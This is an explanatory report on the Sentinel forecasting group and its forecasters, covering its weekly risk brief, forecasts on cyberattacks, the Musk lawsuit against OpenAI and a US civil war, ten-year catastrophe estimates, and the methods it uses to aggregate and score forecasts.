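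Sentinel cut back emergency response in 2025 for lack of money, and by July 2026 it called its response team "somewhat inactive". The team has nine members, including both founders but not Kapur. To revive it, Sentinel wanted $150,000 a year for a leader, $130,000 for a system to alert volunteers, $100,000 in emergency cash and $45,000 for three practice drills. Until the team is revived, Kapur and the other forecasters will mostly have to persuade people outside Sentinel to act on their warnings.

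### The weekly brief

For each issue, software collects millions of news items, far more than five part-time forecasters could read, and language models make a first selection. Sentinel has also built tools to search X and Reddit, where it has looked for cases of "AI psychosis", delusions that seem to develop through conversations with a chatbot.

The forecasters discuss what is left, turn some of it into questions with deadlines, and give their probabilities. They return to some questions in later issues. In late 2025, for example, Sentinel lowered its estimate of the chance of a US airstrike on Venezuelan soil before December from 61% to 52% in one week. The brief gives a combined probability and a range for each question, and a coloured circle in the headline marks the overall level of alert. The circle was yellow on 20 April 2026, during the war between the United States and Iran.

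In the April issue of *Sentinel Global Risks Watch*, Sempere (2026) reported forecasts about a plan by some US states to give their electoral votes to whoever wins the national popular vote. If the plan took effect by November 2028, the forecasters' combined estimate was a 2% chance of a US civil war by 2030, with a range of 0.5% to 7%. Without it, their estimate was 1.6%, with a range of 0.45% to 3.5%. The ranges appear to run from the lowest individual answer to the highest. One forecaster had gone from 2.5% to 7%, so the top of the first range was that person's answer. The combined estimates differed little, so the disagreement shows only in the ranges.

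### Forecasts from 2026

Kapur's name is on the third roundup of 2026, from January. In it, the forecasters gave Elon Musk a 31% chance (range 15% to 40%) of winning at least $40 billion from OpenAI. Musk, who helped found OpenAI, accused it of abandoning its mission to benefit humanity in order to become a for-profit company.

Musk lost on 18 May. The jury took two hours to decide that he had sued too late, DW reported, and the judge accepted its verdict and dismissed his claims. Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026) reports that the judge said there was so much evidence for the jury's finding that she had been ready to dismiss the case on the spot. PBS's *Jury throws out Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman* reports that Musk vowed to appeal.

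Unless an appeal succeeds, the 31% forecast has a Brier score of about 0.19 when both outcomes count, compared with 0.50 for a forecast of 50%. The individual forecast of 15% would score 0.045, and the one of 40% would score 0.32, about seven times worse. Kapur may have made either of these forecasts or neither. The verdict also does not show whether the forecasters understood the main dispute, because Musk lost because he missed a deadline, and the jury never had to decide whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission.

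The April issue included several forecasts about cyberattacks. Anthropic had just said that its Claude Mythos model was too dangerous to release, and banks and regulators were studying the risk to the financial system. The forecasters estimated a 14% chance (5% to 25%) that a cyberattack or hacking campaign would cause more than $15 billion in damage by 20 April 2027. They cited three precedents, the email worms Klez, Sobig and Mydoom, all from the early 2000s. Three attacks in about 25 years is a rate of 12% a year, close to the forecast. But if those were the only three, there had been none for two decades, so the forecasters were probably also allowing for the new danger from AI.

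For the worst plausible case, the forecasters estimated a 5% chance of at least $78 billion in damage, although individual estimates of the amount ranged from $10 billion to $300 billion. They therefore considered damage of at least $78 billion about a third as likely as damage of at least $15 billion. They saw a 1.6% chance that a cyberattack would make the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, fall by 27% or more within ten trading days. These questions stay open until April 2027.

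The newsletter's feed credits this issue to Sempere alone, and it is unclear how much Kapur contributed. Reletter's directory entry, *Sentinel Global Risks Watch*, lists Kapur as one of the newsletter's four authors and counted 108 issues by June 2026.

### Ten-year catastrophe estimates

In 2024, seven Samotsvety forecasters estimated which catastrophes Sentinel should worry about most. They gave the chance that each would directly kill more than a million people in a single year at some point in the next ten years. Sempere, one of the seven, named Kapur among the other six. Not everyone answered every question, and the published answers are anonymous.

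| Cause of more than a million deaths in one year | Chance within ten years | Range |
|---|---|---|
| War | 23% | 18% to 40% |
| Natural pandemic | 22% | 10% to 30% |
| Something not on the list | 21% | 15% to 30% |
| A third world war | 12% | 5% to 40% |
| AI | 10% | 1% to 40% |
| Climate change | 2.5% | 1% to 5% |
| Biological weapons | 2.2% | 2% to 2.5% |
| US civil war | 0.92% | 0.05% to 3% |

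The categories overlap, so the percentages can't simply be added up. An AI-designed biological weapon used in a world war would count three times.

Sempere combined these answers by taking the geometric mean of their odds. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it won't happen. Three people answered the question on biological weapons, giving 2%, 2% and 2.5%. As odds, these are 0.02 ÷ 0.98 = 0.0204 (twice) and 0.025 ÷ 0.975 = 0.0256. The cube root of their product is 0.0220. Dividing this by 1 + 0.0220 converts it to a probability of 2.15%, which rounds to 2.2%.

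A plain average would also have given 2.2%, because the answers were so close. The method matters more when people disagree. For a US civil war, the six answers were 0.05%, 0.5%, 2%, 2%, 2% and 3%. Their plain average is 1.6%, but their geometric mean of odds is 0.92%. The geometric mean depends on ratios, so the tenfold gap between 0.05% and 0.5% has a large effect even though it is less than half a percentage point, and one very confident sceptic can lower the result considerably.

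The forecasters first counted four pandemics in the past century that were deadly enough: COVID-19, HIV/AIDS and the influenza pandemics of 1957 and 1968. At that rate, the chance of at least one in ten years is 1 − 0.96¹⁰, or about 34%. Their own estimate was lower, partly because medicine has improved, though they also worried that many people would refuse to take precautions again after COVID-19.

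The answers on AI varied much more. One forecaster saw a 40% chance of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, within ten years. The forecaster put the chance that AI would cause a million deaths in a year at 70% if superintelligence arrived and 20% if it didn't. Overall, that gives 0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.40, or 40%, the top of the published range. This estimate includes deaths from wars fought with AI and from misuse of AI, so AI takeover accounts for only part of it. Another forecaster wavered between 0.2% and 20%.

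The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) cites a survey in which other experts gave much lower figures, with a 0.3% chance of an AI-related catastrophe by 2030 and a 2% chance by 2050. Part of the gap may come from different definitions of catastrophe, but Samotsvety's 10% was for a much shorter period than the 2%.

Sempere was struck by how likely war seemed and how little attention people in his circles gave it. The 21% for something not on the list is at least as important for Sentinel, because nobody can plan for a disaster they haven't thought of, but someone who reads the news widely might notice it starting.

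### Early warning and its accuracy

In making Sentinel's case for early warning, Sempere and Sur argue that most work on catastrophic risk relies on a particular picture of the future, and that years can pass before anyone finds out whether the picture was wrong. They think detailed scenarios like those of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts the course of AI development, have a poor record because they depend on so many conditions. If a scenario has ten steps and each is 80% likely given the ones before, the full scenario has about an 11% chance of happening. Forecasters are also most accurate over weeks and months, which is how far ahead Sentinel usually looks. These are good reasons to monitor the news, but they don't show that anyone will respond in time.

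Sentinel also says it has a small audience and little money. In July 2026 it listed distribution first among its bottlenecks, followed by people and funding. It tries to reach well-connected readers through good free writing and leaves lobbying in Washington to others. In 2025 it had raised about $700,000 of the $1.6 million it wanted, and it employed the equivalent of half a full-time engineer.

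Sentinel estimated that with the full amount it would reduce existential risk by 3.5 basis points (0.035 percentage points), with a range of 0.4 to 11 basis points. Existential risk is the chance of human extinction or of a collapse from which humanity never recovers. Sentinel conceded that its estimate might be too optimistic. There's no obvious way to check it, since nobody can observe how likely extinction would have been without the newsletter.

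In 2025 Sentinel reported a Brier score of 0.1777 but wasn't sure what to compare it with, because it doesn't choose questions for their difficulty. It also didn't say which form of the score it had used. A score of 0.1777 is equivalent to putting 70% on the right answer every time if both outcomes count, or 58% if only one does. It can't be usefully compared with Kapur's 0.276 on Good Judgment Open, because the questions were different and Sentinel's score belongs to the whole team.

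Even an excellent score would come mostly from events like court cases and ceasefires, because the catastrophes Sentinel exists to warn about almost never happen. If its forecasters gave each of 100 unrelated disasters a 1.6% chance and were right, there would be a 20% chance that none of them happened. If the real chance of each was 0.8%, that would rise to 45%. A decade without disasters would therefore be weak evidence that the forecasters had exaggerated the danger. And if someone acted on a warning and prevented the disaster, the forecast would look like a false alarm.

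Automated forecasts of rare disasters are just as hard to score. In September 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute launched a dashboard on which several AI models estimate the chances of catastrophes and update them without human help. Sentinel's forecasters had already agreed in 2025 to help build software that captures their skills, so that they could spend more time deciding what the software should monitor.
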